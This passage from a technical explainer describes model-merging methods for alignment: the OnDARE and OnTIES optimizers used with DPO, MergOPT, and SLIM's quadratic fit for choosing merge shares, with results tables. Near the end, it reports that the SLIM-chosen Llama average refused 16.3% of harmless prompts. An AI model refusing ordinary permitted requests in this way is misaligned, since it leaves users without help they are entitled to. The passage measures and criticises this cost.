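The last term is now the change that SFT made to the base model, and it stays the same throughout training. It pushes the model further in the direction that SFT had already taken, away from the base, rather than back toward either earlier checkpoint. The push is tiny, since at α = 10⁻⁶, 1,000 steps would add only 0.1% of the SFT change. But the method doesn't gradually interpolate with the base model, and there is no clear reason to expect it to restore calibration or diversity.

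One version of the optimizer, OnDARE, randomly drops parts of both terms, as DARE does. Another, OnTIES, follows TIES-Merging. Lu and colleagues trained three models with DPO, and the table shows the two larger ones. The general score is an average over seven categories, including mathematics, programming and knowledge.

| Starting model | Version | General score | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) |
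|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | Before DPO | 57.3 | 6.97 | 10.7 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Ordinary DPO | 58.4 | 7.18 | 11.7 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Linear average after DPO | 58.2 | 6.90 | 10.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | DPO with OnDARE | 59.5 | 7.30 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Before DPO | 57.7 | 7.97 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary DPO | 58.0 | 8.04 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Linear average after DPO | 56.8 | 8.15 | 24.1 |
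| Llama 3 8B | DPO with OnDARE | 59.3 | 8.23 | 25.7 |

OnDARE improved all three measures for both models and for the 1.8-billion-weight Qwen model. But ordinary DPO had not lowered the general score of any of the three models, so there was little alignment tax to remove. About 70% of Llama's gain in general score came from one category, which tests whether a model slips into another language mid-answer.

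Part of the benefit may come from dropping updates rather than from merging. ChildTuning, which only drops updates, gave Llama about three quarters of OnDARE's gain on MT-Bench and two thirds of its gain on AlpacaEval, but little of its gain in general score.

The share α must be chosen carefully. In tests on the smallest model, the general score peaked at 41.8 with α = 5 × 10⁻⁶ and fell to 7.4 at 10⁻⁴. MT-Bench scores declined steadily as α rose. (The paper's text describes the opposite trend, but its table clearly shows the decline.) Lu and colleagues suggest starting the search for α at about 10⁻⁷.

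Merging less often reduced the advantage on MT-Bench, and scores approached those of ordinary training as the gap between merges grew to 200 steps. The optimizer also helped maintain scores when the usual penalty was very weak. At β = 0.001, Qwen1.5 7B stayed above 6.9 on MT-Bench with OnTIES but fell to 6.25 with ordinary DPO. The method requires extra memory to store a copy of the weight changes from SFT, about 14 GB for a model with 7 billion weights in a 16-bit format.

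A related method, *MergOPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), prepares models during fine-tuning to be averaged later. It perturbs the weight updates with shifts like those that merging causes, so the finished model degrades less when a developer merges it with others.

### Choosing shares for eight models

Averaging many models moves much of the work from training to testing. With eight models, and each model's share of the average set in steps of a tenth, there are 19,448 possible averages. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) chooses the shares after testing only 36 averages.

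They test each model alone and each pair in equal shares, which for eight models makes 8 + 28 = 36 tests. They then fit a quadratic function that matches every measured score:

predicted score = Σ_k λ_k(2λ_k − 1)M_k + Σ_{i<j} 4λ_iλ_j M_ij

M_k is the score of model k, and M_ij is the score of the equal average of models i and j. If two models score 60 and 50 and their equal average scores 62, the predicted score for shares of 0.7 and 0.3 is 16.8 − 6.0 + 52.1, or about 62.9. A computer can find in seconds the shares with the highest predicted score.

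Jeong and colleagues tried this with eight fine-tuned versions each of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each set, two models were trained for following instructions, two for mathematics, two for programming, one for translation and one for safety. The models came from various kinds of fine-tuning, so this setting is broader than a soup of reward-trained copies. They aimed for a high average score across the five areas.

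On 150 untested mixtures of all eight models, the predictions were off by an average of 1.9 points for Gemma and 1.1 for Llama, and they ranked the mixtures nearly correctly. They were much less reliable for individual areas. For Gemma's mathematics scores, the predicted and actual rankings were slightly negatively correlated.

The method gave no weight to the mathematics, programming or translation models. For Gemma, it chose 0.29 and 0.45 for the two instruction models and 0.26 for the safety model. For Llama, it chose 0.70 for one instruction model and 0.30 for the safety model. The table shows average scores on the tests used to choose the shares and on separate tests:

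| Method | Tests needed | Gemma, choice tests | Gemma, separate tests | Llama, choice tests | Llama, separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of all eight | 0 | 50.1 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 33.2 |
| Best of the 36 tested | 36 | 65.3 | 52.1 | 57.4 | 43.2 |
| SLIM | 36 | 66.2 | 50.3 | 56.6 | 47.3 |
| Evolutionary search | 200 | 67.4 | 49.0 | 64.6 | 45.5 |

Equal shares did badly, so choosing the shares is worthwhile. The quadratic function adds less. Keeping the best of the 36 tested models did better than SLIM on the separate tests for Gemma and worse on those for Llama. A developer with only a few models could start with that simpler rule.

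Llama's result also depends heavily on the weight given to safety in the target. When Jeong and colleagues halved that weight, the predicted best average no longer contained the safety model. The average chosen with the original weight refused 75.6% of harmful prompts in the separate safety test, but it also refused 16.3% of harmless ones, the highest rate among the 11 methods compared. Its translation score was 31.9, against 49.5 for the best tested pair. Setting separate minimum scores for refusing harmful prompts, answering harmless ones and translating, as in the procedure for choosing a single λ, would avoid hiding these losses in one number.

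In SLIM, the shares of the eight fine-tuned models add up to 1, leaving no share for the base model. Jeong and colleagues multiplied all the chosen shares by factors from 1 to 3.5, which extrapolates away from the base. A factor of 1.5 raised Gemma's average on the separate tests from 50.6 to 53.7, but factors of 2 and above reduced Llama's programming score to almost zero. Jeong and colleagues did not try factors below 1, which would move the average back towards the base.

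A developer could explore that direction by treating the base model as a ninth ingredient, which raises the number of tests from 36 to 45. The target would have to include calibration or diversity, because otherwise the search would give the base model no weight for preserving them. A quadratic function changes smoothly, so it could miss a sudden loss of refusals, and the chosen average would still need its own safety tests.
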